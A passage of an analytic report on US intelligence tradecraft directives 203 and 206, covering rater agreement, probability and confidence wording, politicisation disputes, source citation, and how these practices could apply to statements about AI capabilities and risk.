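ODNI has amended the 2015 text twice. One amendment changed the position of the ombudsman, who hears analysts' complaints about bias or political pressure. It made the ombudsman independent within ODNI, reporting directly to the deputy director for mission integration. ODNI's copy is dated 21 January 2022 but cites a memorandum signed in August 2022. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Evaluation of Controls over the Application of Analytic Standards* (2023) gives the more plausible date of 21 December 2022.

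The other amendment requires agency heads to ensure that analysts receive annual training in the standards. This amendment probably came after July 2023, when the inspector general was still describing the older wording on training. Congress had ordered annual training in a law of 23 December 2022, which let agencies combine it with other courses. In December 2025, Congress changed the law to require a separate course that covers how to report bias and politicisation, according to the U.S. Code. It also told the Director to send Congress a yearly list of the reports that drew complaints. But the same act ended the requirement to brief the intelligence committees each year on ODNI's own reviews of analysis.

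Jay Clayton became Director in August 2026. According to *Secret Chaos Inside Trump's Spy Agency Exposed* (Palmer, 2026), he has since made sweeping changes to undo the work of his last two predecessors. But he does not appear to have revised the directive.

Agencies have applied the rules unevenly. The inspector general examined the Army, Navy and Marine Corps intelligence centres and Cyber Command. During the pandemic, newly hired analysts at the three centres and military analysts at Cyber Command did not receive training in the standards. The three centres reviewed reports against the standards but had no minimum number to check. Cyber Command had no formal duty to do such reviews, and it held no review board from March 2020 to at least March 2023. At all four organisations, the ombudsman also had other duties.

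### Fifteen raters and 64 reports

ODNI has a detailed scoring guide for checking reports against the directive. In *Better Together* (2019), Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues tested whether different people using the guide would give the same report similar scores. Three of them had raised this question in their 2018 paper on ODNI as an ombudsman.

The researchers recruited 15 people at the University of Melbourne who had research training in the humanities and experience marking essays. After two hours of training and practice, the raters spent four days scoring 64 reports on four invented intelligence problems. On most criteria, they rated each report poor, fair, good or excellent. The researchers left out the criterion on explaining changes of view because the invented problems had no earlier reports.

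The researchers measured agreement with the intra-class correlation, which is roughly the share of variation in scores that comes from differences between the reports rather than from differences between raters or chance. By a common convention, a value below 0.40 is poor and one above 0.75 is excellent.

| Raters whose scores are averaged | Agreement |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.61 |
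| 6 | 0.77 |
| 15 | 0.90 |

With a single rater, almost two thirds of the variation came from something other than the quality of the reports. If r is the agreement for one rater, a standard formula predicts the agreement for the average of k raters:

**agreement for k raters = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)**

With r = 0.366 and three raters, the formula gives 0.63, close to the measured 0.61. Marcoci and colleagues recommend at least three raters per report, but three is a bare minimum, because the 95% confidence interval for three raters ran from 0.42 to 0.80.

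Dropping the criterion on visual information raised agreement among three raters to 0.76, almost as high as agreement among six. The raters interpreted that criterion very differently, and a report's score on it had little relation to its scores on the others.

The raters' comments help explain the disagreements. Some found it hard to tell "fair" from "good". Others complained that one criterion covered several qualities, when a report might have some but not others. They did not know how much each criterion should count, so some probably applied their own weights. Several described the work as "box-ticking", because a report could gain marks for putting its evidence and assumptions under separate headings even if it did so badly. One rater recalled a report that scored highly for its clear message although it did not answer the question. Another pointed out that a report could score better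 by giving a probability without explaining it than by explaining it wrongly.

The raters were new to the guide, so ODNI's own reviewers might agree with each other more. But real reports are longer and harder to judge than the invented ones, and Marcoci and colleagues do not know which difference matters more. They also worry that analysts may interpret the standards as inconsistently when writing reports as the raters did when scoring them.

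### Whether meeting the standards makes judgments more accurate

Raters can agree that a report meets the standards even if its conclusion is wrong. Marcoci and colleagues left it to future research to test whether high-scoring reports are more often correct, and no published study appears to have done so since.

On the scoring guide's criterion for "accurate judgments", reviewers rate whether the judgments are "unclear", "conditioned" or "unconditioned". This measures how the analyst stated the judgments, not whether they proved true, which a reviewer usually cannot know when a report comes out. Scores on this criterion correlated only weakly (0.19) with scores on the rest of the guide, compared with 0.38 to 0.53 for the six criteria on sources, reasoning and relevance.

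The closest experimental evidence is the trial of Heuer's method with British analysts. The trained group did more of what the fourth standard requires but was no more accurate. The trial used one simple problem, so it does not rule out a benefit on harder ones.

A better test would use old reports whose judgments have since proved right or wrong, scored by raters who do not know the outcomes. Each report would need several raters because single raters are so inconsistent. If the true correlation between good reasoning and accuracy were 0.5, a study with one rater per report would tend to find a correlation of only about 0.3, and could easily miss the relationship. With 15 raters per report, it would find about 0.47.

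The standards could be useful even if they did not improve accuracy. Readers who can see an analyst's assumptions can reject them, and later reviewers can find where the reasoning failed.

An accurate report can also have no effect on a decision. In *Estimating the estimators*, Griffin recalls a National Intelligence Council report that the Washington Post revealed in March 2026. The Council had concluded that even a large American assault on Iran would be unlikely to remove its military and clerical leadership. The administration would not say whether anyone had briefed President Trump on this before he ordered an attack.

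### Political independence as a test

The 2007 directive, as quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *DNI Issues Directives on Analytical Standards, DOCEX*, forbade analysts to distort assessments "with the intent of supporting or advocating" a policy. The 2015 version does not mention intent and adds that a preference for a policy must not influence analysts' judgments. Reviewers therefore no longer have to prove a motive, but they must still decide whether a preference influenced the assessment.

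On 20 February 2026, the CIA (2026) announced that its director, John Ratcliffe, had ordered the retraction or substantial revision of 19 reports from the past decade. The President's Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel from outside the agencies, had selected them from hundreds, and an internal review led by Ratcliffe's deputy agreed with the selection. The CIA said the reports had not met the tradecraft standards or the requirement of political independence. It withdrew 17 and revised two, according to The Independent's *Trump’s CIA pulls 19 intelligence reports*.

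The CIA published redacted versions of three of the 19 assessments it retracted or revised. They covered pressure on LGBT activists in the Middle East and North Africa (2015), shortages of contraceptives during the pandemic (2020), and women's role in recruiting for white extremist movements (2021). Analysts wrote one under each of the last three presidents, including Trump in his first term. Most of the others concerned diversity, equity and inclusion, according to a New York Times report cited in News' *CIA retracts or revises 19 intelligence assessments* (2026).

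The agency's defenders objected to the reports on different grounds. A senior CIA official told journalists that the reports dealt with inappropriate topics and that some relied on biased sources. Tom Cotton, the Republican chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said that reports of this kind "contain no intelligence". Under the directive, a poor choice of topic would breach the standard on relevance, and undisclosed bias in a source would breach the standard on sources. Neither breach would prove that analysts wrote a report to serve a policy. In its announcement, the CIA did not say which standard each report had failed.

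Mark Warner, the committee's senior Democrat, said that a politically appointed body appeared to be dictating what analysis was acceptable. Stabile argued in Lawfare that the analysis in the report on extremism was strong and that withdrawing the report served the administration's political agenda. The Contrarian's *When Intelligence Judgments Become the Problem* warns that the retractions may teach analysts which conclusions are acceptable.

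The list of topics does little to settle the dispute, because a board looking for politically motivated analysis would expect to find it on subjects that earlier administrations favoured, and a board trying to remove unwelcome subjects would choose much the same reports. Knowing whether the board also flagged reports that leaned towards the current administration's views would help more. Agency staff could also mix the 19 reports with others from the same years and have at least three raters score them all without knowing which ones the board chose. If the 19 scored no worse than the rest, poor tradecraft would be an unlikely reason for withdrawing them.

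The CIA had also criticised its own past work in 2025, when it released a memo on the agencies' conclusion that Russia had interfered in the 2016 election to help Trump. Lyngaas (2026), in *CIA retracts intel reports that agency says failed to meet standards*, notes that the memo found fault with the analysis but did not directly contradict any earlier intelligence. A report's methods may be flawed even if its conclusion is true.

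### Analysis that nobody writes

Raters can only score reports that were written, so they miss cases where political pressure stops an analyst from writing one. In 2026, two former officials and a current one told Reuters that some analysts were avoiding assessments at odds with the White House's views for fear of retaliation, according to The Straits Times' *‘Little lily pads’*. The officials did not say which topics the analysts avoided. Avoiding assessments for this reason breaches the eighth standard, under which reports should include all judgments useful to the reader.

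Dismissals and revoked security clearances made that fear more plausible. Tulsi Gabbard, Director until mid-2026, claimed to have dismissed about 30% of ODNI's staff, some 500 people. Her office also revoked the clearances of current and former officials. Bill Pulte, acting Director that summer, began with layoffs at the National Counterterrorism Center. William Ruger, the deputy director to whom the ombudsman reported, left soon afterwards along with some of the National Intelligence Council's senior staff, according to a report that Griffin cites.

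Curlee (2026), in *What They Want to Hear*, argues that the firings and revocations are teaching analysts that they must stay silent to keep their jobs. She served in analytic leadership at the CIA and worked at the White House in 2025, so she was well placed to observe this. She also says the National Security Council fired her that year for being transgender, which gives her a personal reason to criticise the administration.

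Reuters also reported that the CIA had stopped co-writing assessments with the Council, which relied heavily on the agency, and that none of the Council's assessments had focused on the war in Iran. ODNI replied that output was close to "historic trendlines", and the CIA said it "participates fully". Both accounts could be true, because an agency can produce its usual number of reports while avoiding one subject.

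The ombudsman and staff surveys are better suited to finding this than scoring is. Analysts outside ODNI must normally complain within their own agency first, and a frightened analyst may not complain at all, but a survey goes to everyone. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 2342, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) describes an annual survey in which each agency would ask its staff about the objectivity of analysis and send the results to Congress. The act passed that December includes such a survey.

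Officials can also bypass the standards. According to Curlee, the White House declassified selected raw intelligence in July 2026 to back claims of election interference that the agencies' finished analysis did not support. The directive applies to the agencies' analysis, not to a president's choice of which raw reports to publish.

### Proposals for reform

Some critics want to change what the standards emphasise. A 2026 article in The Cipher Brief argued that analysis is useless without a clear link to a decision or a future threat. It complained that relevance is only the fifth of nine tradecraft standards, on the sixth page of an eight-page document, which could lead analysts to conclude that it is not a primary concern. The order is weak evidence of importance because the directive does not rank the standards. But the relative importance of the criteria was also unclear in Melbourne,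 where raters had no guidance on how much each should count. Adding up the scores gave visual information the same maximum as the separation of evidence from assumption.

Giving more weight to relevance might also make analysts more tempted to please the reader. Griffin describes an old disagreement about this. Sherman Kent, who shaped the CIA's early analysis, thought that analysts should bring decision makers facts they might be neglecting, without recommending a policy. In 1995, Paul Wolfowitz, later a senior Pentagon official, complained that analysts used their independence to hide ignorance or their own policy bias. The CIA made a similar accusation against those who wrote the 19 reports. If Wolfowitz was right, analysts need outside criticism. But a panel chosen by the President is poorly placed to provide it, because he is the reader analysts have most reason to please.

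Marcoci and colleagues propose rewriting the criteria so that each covers a single issue. This would probably make scores more consistent and give less credit for headings alone, but it would not protect an analyst who reports something unwelcome. Former officials from both parties are working at Stanford's Hoover Institution on plans to rebuild the agencies under the next administration. The legal requirements for annual training and for the yearly list of disputed reports will expire in December 2027 unless Congress renews them.

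## Likelihood and analytic confidence as separate statements

Under Directive 203, analysts should state how likely each major judgment is and how firm its basis is. A weather forecaster who gives a 50% chance of rain may have run a good model showing that rain and no rain are equally likely, or may have no data and be guessing. The likelihood is the same in both cases, but analytic confidence is high in the first and low in the second. American agencies worked on the wording of likelihood for decades before they tried to standardise confidence, and they have had less success with confidence.

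### A "serious possibility"

In March 1951, an American intelligence estimate concluded that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's allies "should be considered a serious possibility" that year. Sherman Kent, who helped run the office that produced it, described this in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), an essay for the CIA's journal. According to *How likely is "likely"?* (Collins, 2018), Kent took the phrase to mean a chance of about 65%. When he asked his colleagues on the Board of National Estimates, they gave answers from 20% to 80%.

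The CIA's *Def of Estimative Expressions* records the numbers that analysts and policy staff attached to phrases such as "serious possibility". The analysts' most common answer for that phrase was 60% and the policy staff's was 70%, but only about half of each group answered within 10 points of its most common answer. They agreed much more on "unlikely", which about 80% of each group placed within 10 points of 20%.

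Directive 203 gives analysts a fixed list of likelihood terms, each with a range of probabilities. British analysts use a similar list, called a yardstick, which the UK government traces to Defence Intelligence in the early 2000s.

| American terms | American range | British term | British range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% | Remote chance | 0–5% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
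| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance, roughly even odds | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40–50% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% | Likely, probable | 55–75% |
| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95–100% |

Unlike the American ranges, the British ones have gaps between them, so a British analyst who thinks the chance is 37% has no term for it and must decide whether it is closer to 35% or 40%.

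Some of the ranges are wide, such as the American "unlikely", which covers odds from 1 in 5 to almost even. The problem is worse at the bottom of the scale, where "remote" covers both a 1 in 25 chance and a 1 in 100 chance, and the American list has no term for anything smaller. In *Assessing Uncertainty in Intelligence* (2012), the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman and the economist Richard Zeckhauser point out that this matters most for disasters, and that Cold War estimates repeatedly called a Soviet attack unlikely. A yearly risk of 1% would have justified a very different defence policy from a risk of 0.01%, but the estimates did little to help policymakers tell the two apart.

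### Words against numbers

Analysts must have a rough number in mind to pick the right term, so they could print the number, but they rarely have. Friedman and Zeckhauser found that only 16 (4%) of 379 declassified National Intelligence Estimates from 1964 to 1994 used numbers for probability, even counting phrases such as "close to even". The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) defends the use of words on the grounds that most intelligence judgments do not rest on quantitative data and that readers might take "55%" to be more precise than it is.

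Experiments support printing the numerical ranges. In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) tested 924 people online on the American terms. Some saw only the words, while others could open a table of the ranges, hover over a term to see its range, or read the range in brackets after the term. People's interpretations matched the directive 32% of the time with words alone and 66% of the time with brackets. The table and the hover text made no substantial difference. *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes*, a reanalysis of these data, also describes an experiment in which 1,202 people read a mock assessment that used NATO's terms. Those who saw ranges, with or without the words, understood the terms significantly better than those who saw only words.

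When a report states likelihood only in words, readers may supply their own numbers. In a study by Stastny and Lehner, five analysts gave their own forecasts on a set of questions just before reading worded intelligence reports on them. They then estimated the probability that each report implied. Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market*, found a correlation of 0.52 between the two sets of numbers. Some correlation is natural, because a good report and a good forecaster should both be closer to the truth than chance. But the analysts' estimates of what the reports implied were also less accurate than their own forecasts. Mandel thinks they had trouble extracting a forecast from the text and fell back on what they already believed.

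*Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* (Collins and Mandel, 2019) found that verbal probabilities convey implied recommendations more clearly than they convey probability, while numbers convey probability more clearly than recommendations. A minister may take "an attack is unlikely" as a reason to stand down, but decide to prepare after reading "30%". Analysts who are supposed to leave policy to others therefore have a further reason to prefer numbers.

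In The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, a former analyst argues that the seven American bands are too fine and proposes four instead. He says nobody can forecast human behaviour to within five percentage points. But the band for "likely" is 25 points wide, and the narrowest bands are at the ends of the scale, where small differences matter most. His report that only a tiny share of the thousands of assessments he wrote or edited used the directive's framework is more worrying. If analysts write "likely" without checking the directive's definition, readers who do check it may assume a range the writer never intended.

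### Two judgments of 60%

Suppose two analysts each think there is a 60% chance that a government will carry out its latest threat. One has found ten comparable threats, of which the government carried out six. The other has found 100, of which it carried out 60.

A beta distribution, written Beta(a, b), can describe each analyst's belief. It weights every possible rate p, from 0 to 1, in proportion to p^(a−1) × (1−p)^(b−1). Here a and b work like counts of cases for and against, and the average is a/(a + b). If the analysts have no other information, their beliefs are Beta(6, 4) and Beta(60, 40). Each new case adds one to a or b, so after five threats that the government fails to carry out, the beliefs become Beta(6, 9) and Beta(60, 45).

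| | Beta(6, 4) | Beta(60, 40) |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 60% | 60% |
| Range that contains 95% of the weight | 30% to 86% | 50% to 69% |
| Average after five contrary cases | 6/15 = 40% | 60/105 = 57% |
| Contrary cases in a row needed to fall below 50% | 3 | 21 |

The likelihood is 60% in both columns. Everything else in the table depends on how much evidence the analyst has, which a confidence level is supposed to convey.

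A minister who has to act today, and should act only if the chance is above 50%, should make the same decision on either analyst's advice. The difference between the analysts matters when the minister can wait for more cases. Five more cases have about a 13% chance of pushing the ten-case analyst's probability below 50% and changing the decision. They could not do this to the 100-case analyst's probability, which would still be 57% if all five were contrary.

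Most intelligence judgments concern single events with no obvious set of comparable cases, so analysts cannot get a and b from existing records. They can still estimate how much a few new reports would change their judgment, which words such as "moderate" do not specify.

### Sylvania and Freedonia

ODNI's directive forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence, "to avoid confusion". Someone who reads "we have high confidence that an attack is unlikely" may blend the two. Separate sentences let analysts explain each one. Readers could infer from the rule that the two are independent, so that any likelihood may go with any confidence level.

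Researchers at the US National Intelligence University reject this in the paper that ODNI released in 2024. They offer two invented judgments:

- Sylvania probably will invade Freedonia tomorrow. We have moderate confidence in this judgment.
- Sylvania almost certainly will invade Freedonia tomorrow. We have low confidence in this judgment.

They call the first plausible and the second nonsensical. Arithmetic partly supports them. "Almost certainly" means at least 95%, so the right figure can be at most five points higher, and the analyst cannot believe that it might equally well be much higher or much lower. A very high or very low likelihood therefore limits how uncertain the analyst can be about it.

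But it does not remove that uncertainty. A belief of 97% that rests on the equivalent of ten cases, Beta(9.7, 0.3), would fall to 65% after five contrary cases, while one that rests on the equivalent of 100 would fall only to 92%. A doctor who has run no tests can also be nearly certain that a patient does not have a rare disease, because hardly anybody has it. The evidence about this patient is poor, but the likelihood is still correct.

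The Sylvania example seems absurd because countries very rarely invade each other on a given day. An analyst could be almost certain of an invasion tomorrow only because of strong evidence about Sylvania, and that evidence would justify more than low confidence. The opposite forecast does not seem odd: "Sylvania almost certainly will not invade Freedonia tomorrow. We have low confidence in this judgment, because we have no sources in its army." How closely likelihood and confidence are related depends on whether the likelihood comes from the base rate or from evidence about the particular case.

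### How confidence levels developed

In the 1950s, American analysts used "confidence" mainly for margins of error in estimated numbers, such as Soviet steel output. Kent's 1964 essay did not discuss confidence. In 1976, the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's main analytic agency, tried printing a percentage for the probability of each judgment and a letter for the analyst's confidence in the sources. This would have kept likelihood and confidence separate, but the agency dropped the experiment.

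Analysts long continued to confuse likelihood with confidence. *On the Accuracy*, an older article in the CIA's journal, describes Kent's probability terms as ways of conveying a "degree of confidence". By the early 2000s, estimates often stated confidence levels without defining them. The October 2002 estimate expressed "high confidence" that Iraq was continuing its weapons programmes, but readers could not tell whether this meant the claim was 90% likely or that the analysts agreed it was more likely than not.

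After the 2004 Act, the National Intelligence Council began to include a box of definitions in its products. In its 2007 estimate on Iran's nuclear programme, high confidence meant high-quality information, moderate confidence meant credible and plausible information without enough corroboration, and low confidence meant information too fragmentary for solid inferences. The estimate's key judgments did not follow these definitions. Friedman and Zeckhauser counted 19 places where the judgments used "confidence" in place of a probability, and none that gave both a probability and a confidence level. One judgment, made "with moderate confidence", was that Iran had not restarted its weapons programme by mid-2007, but readers could not tell from this whether the chance that it had restarted was 20% or 40%.

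In 2013, after senior readers complained, Robert Cardillo, a deputy director of national intelligence, told the Council to state probability and confidence separately. The 2015 directive made this a rule. ODNI listed what confidence may rest on, including the quantity and quality of sources and the analysts' understanding of the topic, but did not define low, moderate or high confidence. The university researchers report that agencies agreed on the three labels but disagreed on the criteria. All put the quality of sources first, while some also counted the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the risk of deception. This disagreement is probably why the directive does not define the labels.

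Analysts now seem to default to "moderate" in most products, according to the same paper. The middle level is the easiest to defend when the criteria are vague. A label that analysts attach to nearly everything gives a reader almost no information, as with the B2 rating that officers gave to most reports in the army's field exercise.

The researchers proposed four options in 2019:

1. **Reinforce.** Keep the levels, define them clearly and apply the definitions across all agencies, after a trial that is allowed to fail.
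2. **Refine.** Rebuild the concept, because it borrows from statistics without the calculations that gave it meaning there.
3. **Replace.** Adopt another way of expressing uncertainty.
4. **Do nothing.**

They doubted that better guidance alone would work, since agencies had already revised it many times. ODNI's later amendments did not change the confidence rules in the directive, so there it has so far chosen the fourth option. Britain has a separate framework of Analytical Confidence Ratings, which the UK government describes as covering a "different but related" aspect of uncertainty from the yardstick.

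### What readers take confidence to mean

Readers often interpret a confidence level as a probability. Irwin and Mandel (2022), in *Communicating uncertainty in national security intelligence*, ran two experiments with 481 and 624 people, including 41 intelligence analysts. They asked participants to turn confidence terms into numerical ranges. Higher confidence mainly moved the ranges up or down the scale, when it should have made them narrower. Experts and non-experts both made this mistake, so stating likelihood and confidence in separate sentences may not be enough to stop readers from confusing them. About a quarter of the experts and more than half of the non-experts also gave incoherent numbers for "likely" and "unlikely" when other tasks came between the questions.

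Friedman and Zeckhauser blame the concept more than the readers. In *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, they argue that one word covers three separate properties of a judgment:

- **Reliability of the evidence:** how far the judgment rests on facts about the case rather than on what the analyst believed beforehand.
- **Range of reasonable opinion:** how widely sensible people could differ about the right probability.
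- **Responsiveness to new information:** how much the judgment might change with more time and collection.

To test whether these distinctions affect decisions, they gave 223 officials at the National War College, most of them military officers, three short scenarios, such as a raid to free hostages from a compound. Each scenario gave a probability, such as 60% or 75% that the hostages were there, followed by a good or bad rating on each property. The probability, the level of disagreement and the responsiveness had statistically significant effects on decisions about whether to act, and the reliability of the evidence narrowly missed significance.

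The officials combined the properties sensibly when deciding whether to wait. On a scale from 1 to 7, their average support for delay was above 5 when the analysts expected new information to change their view, whether or not the analysts disagreed. When new information was unlikely to help, average support was 5.0 if the analysts disagreed and 4.3 if they agreed. A single label such as "moderate confidence" would have hidden this pattern.

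Another 1,000 people recruited online made political forecasts and rated each one on all three properties. They gave a forecast the same rating on all three only 17% of the time. The experiment shows that untrained people can tell the properties apart, but it does not show that their ratings were right.

The three properties conflicted in 2007, when analysts concluded that Syria was building a nuclear reactor at al-Kibar. Michael Hayden, then the CIA's director, later recalled being sure that it was part of a weapons programme. But he had found no plant for extracting the bomb material and no sign of work on a weapon, so he gave President Bush the judgment with low confidence. Bush decided not to strike. The reactor was years from producing enough material for a bomb, so the United States had time to collect more information. Had it been weeks away, the decision would have been much harder,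 even with the same likelihood and the same poor evidence.

### Two recent judgments with low confidence

In January 2025, the CIA announced that it assessed "with low confidence" that a research-related origin of COVID-19 was more likely than a natural one. The directive forbids putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence of an analytic product, though this was a statement to the press. The likelihood is also vague, since "more likely" could mean 51% or 95% if those are the only two possible origins. The CIA added that both origins remained plausible, and other American agencies had earlier leaned towards a natural origin, also with low confidence. The CIA published neither a range nor a reason for its low confidence, but with invented ones, a fuller statement might read: "The virus probably had a research-related origin (55–80%). We have low confidence in this judgment,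 because we have little direct evidence from the first weeks of the outbreak." Readers need both statements, because they would think the question nearly settled if they saw only the likelihood and might think the CIA had no view if they saw only "low confidence".

The DIA's first assessment of the American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 leaked within days. According to press reports, it judged that the strikes had set the programme back by only a few months, while President Trump was claiming that they had destroyed the sites. Officials responded by stressing that the assessment was preliminary and had low confidence. The label was fair, because the damage was deep underground and no one had yet been able to inspect it. But low confidence means that the estimate could change a lot, in either direction, as more information arrives. It is not evidence that the strikes set the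 programme back by many years. Officials who use the label to dismiss an unwelcome judgment are treating low confidence as low likelihood, the same confusion that Irwin and Mandel found in the laboratory.

### Letting confidence set the weight of base rates

*From Outside View to Intelligence Estimate* (Jackisch, 2026) proposes using the analyst's confidence to help set the final probability. Jackisch, who works at a methodology unit of the BND, Germany's foreign intelligence service, argues that analysts neglect base rates, which are how often something happens in comparable cases. In his method, the analyst states the base rate, then a probability based on the details of the case, then a level of confidence that reflects the evidence, the analyst's expertise and how predictable the subject is. The confidence level determines how far the final figure may move from the base rate towards the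 analyst's own.

The idea fits the beta example. Suppose coups have followed protests of a certain kind 10% of the time, and details of the present case suggest 60%. In symbols, with w as the weight that the confidence level allows:

**final probability = base rate + w × (analyst's probability − base rate)**

If the base rate counts for as much as the analyst's evidence, w is one half and the answer is 35%. If the analyst's evidence counts for ten times as much as the base rate, w is 10/11 and the answer is about 55%. Bayes' rule gives the same results for beta distributions.

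The method would give readers one usable number and stop analysts from pairing a dramatic forecast with a "low confidence" label that nobody notices. But readers could not tell from the final figure alone how strong the evidence was, since 35% could come from thin evidence about a frightening case or thorough evidence about an ordinary one. Analysts who had already allowed for the base rate in their own figure would count it twice. The result also depends heavily on which past cases they treat as comparable.

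### Two AI statements rewritten

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level of cyber capability in its safety policy. As a trigger for precautions, this was adequate. The company tightened its controls and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet them, which was sensible even at a modest probability. For a bank or hospital deciding how urgently to strengthen its defences, the sentence was much less useful. *On the Accuracy* makes the same point about writing that something "is possible", which it calls no judgment of probability at all. In the directive's form, the announcement might have read:

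> There is a roughly even chance (45–55%) that Astra has reached the Critical level. We have low confidence in this judgment because we have completed only some of the relevant tests, and the remaining results could change it substantially.

The figure and the reasons are illustrations, because OpenAI's phrase gave neither a likelihood nor a confidence level. "Cannot rule out" fits a chance of 5% or 80%, and it would have remained true whether or not Astra turned out to be Critical. OpenAI classified the model as Critical on 1 September. With the rewritten version, outsiders could check OpenAI's estimates against the outcomes. If OpenAI made ten such even-chance announcements and all ten models proved Critical, outsiders could conclude that OpenAI had been understating the danger.

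OpenAI also decides what counts as Critical, so the rewritten version is still partly a forecast of the company's own decision. A better forecast would name something outsiders could check, such as whether a model breaks into a specified, well-defended test network without human help.

Timeline forecasts have different gaps. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that, if the trend held, AI systems could be capable in 2027 of tasks that take a person weeks. The "if" leaves out how likely the trend is to hold, and "could" leaves out how likely the result is if it does. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the trend holds, a 95% chance of reaching such tasks if it does, and a 20% chance if it does not. The overall likelihood is then 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.2, or about 73%. Anthropic also did not specify the kind of task or the success rate. A rewritten forecast could be:

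> It is likely (55–80%) that by the end of 2027 an AI model will complete half of the software tasks that take a skilled person 80 hours. We have low confidence in this judgment, because it extrapolates from one organisation's measurements to tasks much longer than any that organisation tested.

The likelihood is fairly robust to the speed of the trend. Anthropic put the best models at 12-hour tasks in March 2026, and 80 hours is about 2.7 doublings away. At one doubling every four months, models would get there in early 2027. At METR's slowest figure of 196 days, they would get there around September 2027. The confidence is low because METR's tests, on which Anthropic's figure rests, contain no task nearly as long as 80 hours, and a faster or slower trend would not change that. A new set of 80-hour tasks, timed with real engineers, could raise the confidence considerably without changing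 the likelihood.

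## Describing and citing sources under Directive 206

Directive 206 sets out how American intelligence analysts should describe and cite the sources for their judgments. It is meant to help readers assess the quality of those sources and find the original documents. ODNI issued the current version, *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, in January 2015 to replace one from 2007.

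### What analysts must cite

The rules apply to finished reports of the types that each agency puts on a central list, but not to drafts. In these reports, analysts must add a numbered endnote each time the text names a source, and each time a judgment, an alternative hypothesis or a confidence level depends on a source. For example, if analysts have only moderate confidence because one informant may be lying, the sentence about confidence needs an endnote.

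The endnote lists the organisation that produced the information, the document's identifier, title, date, page and secrecy markings, and a description of the source's quality. It should point to the most original usable source, so an analyst who read about a system card in a newspaper should cite the card. Analysts may list background reading separately, but not just to show how much they have read.

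Identifiers make it easier to find every paper that relied on a discredited source, but each one identifies a report, not the person behind it. Curveball's almost 100 reports would each have had a different identifier, and a reader might still have taken them for the work of several people.

Analysts must keep a record of any source that may change or disappear, such as a web page or a phone call, for at least a year. For estimates that cover a stated period, they must keep the record for that period or for five years, whichever is shorter. AI assessors need to keep similar records because developers revise their documents, as Anthropic did when it reworded its CB-2 threshold for weapons. In a crisis, analysts may issue a report without full sourcing, but they must reissue it with the sourcing within 30 days.

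### Describing a source without naming it

A source descriptor is a short account of what affects the quality or credibility of one source. ODNI lists factors that a descriptor may cover, including the source's access, expertise, motives and possible bias, the age of the information, how it was collected, whether it has been validated, and the risk of deception. Analysts choose the factors that bear on the judgment. They also need a descriptor when the information is much older than the document that contains it.

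For a secret report, analysts must take the descriptor from the report, and must flag and explain any substantial change. This makes it harder for someone who has never met an informant to present the informant as more reliable without disclosing the change. Public sources rarely come with a quality assessment, so analysts may write their own descriptors.

The finance ministry agent who reported that a foreign AI laboratory had closed received the grade A5. A descriptor could tell the reader more:

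> The source is an official who has regular access to the laboratory's budget and whose reports have proved accurate for twelve years. He heard about the closure from a colleague two days before he reported it. He disapproves of the laboratory's spending.

The reader now knows that the agent did not get this report through his usual access, that the news was fresh, and that he may have wanted to believe it, none of which the letter and number show.

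Every detail also makes the source easier to identify. Suppose 400 officials work in the ministry, 30 of them see the budget, and three of those 30 oppose the spending. Calling the source "an official" leaves 400 suspects, while the full descriptor leaves three. The analyst could omit the source's access to the budget, which did not produce this report, and keep the motive and the fact that the information was second-hand. If 50 of the 400 oppose the spending, this shorter descriptor would leave 50 suspects.

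### What analysts may withhold

An endnote must not be classified at a higher level than its report. Analysts may therefore leave out elements such as the title, provided that a reader with the right clearance can still find the source. Copies for readers with lower clearance should keep some sourcing information where possible.

ODNI requires agencies to remove all sourcing information from reports intended for the public. This includes source descriptors as well as endnotes, even descriptors that would expose nobody. The blanket rule has some justification, because a foreign service could gradually identify sources by comparing descriptors across many published reports. The agency must keep the full version on file.

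### Public, commercial and AI-generated sources

In December 2024, ODNI signed Intelligence Community Standard 206-01, which applies the directive to public and commercially available material, including information produced with AI. It replaced an unpublished standard from 2017, according to Federal News Network. ODNI left the new one unclassified, so companies and universities can use it.

Pangea Research explains that when a data provider did not create the data, the citation should state who did, where the data is stored and any changes made to it. This helps readers spot circular reporting. Under such a rule, anyone citing AISI's 4.2-month doubling time for software tasks would have to add that AISI fitted its own curve to METR's data.

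Mason's *Reliable and Verifiable OSINT* reproduces two sample descriptors from the standard. One, for a think tank's website, discloses that the site campaigns for more public spending on a subject, and that its authors do original research but often from one policy position. The other, for a report written by a generative AI tool, gives the platform and the full prompt, which asks for a history of Beijing with citations from *National Geographic*. The prompt does not show whether anyone checked that the citations exist.

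Pangea Research reads the standard as requiring enough detail, such as the model's version and settings, for readers to judge the AI tool's contribution. These details matter even more when the model is the subject of the assessment. An assessor who cites a transcript of a model misbehaving should also state how many times the testers ran the task, because one bad transcript from ten attempts is much more worrying than one from 10,000.

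### Four model descriptors

The descriptors below show how someone assessing AI might follow the directive. The system card and the government statement are real, but the evaluator and the employee are invented.

**A system card**

> Anthropic's September 2026 system card for its model Claude Opus 5.5 assesses whether the model reaches the company's CB-2 threshold for weapons. Anthropic has full access to the test results, but it benefits if readers accept that the model falls short. It also wrote the threshold and has since reworded it. The finding relies on Anthropic's earlier judgment about a similar model, and the card's executive summary cites no outside test of the finding.

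**A test under a confidentiality agreement**

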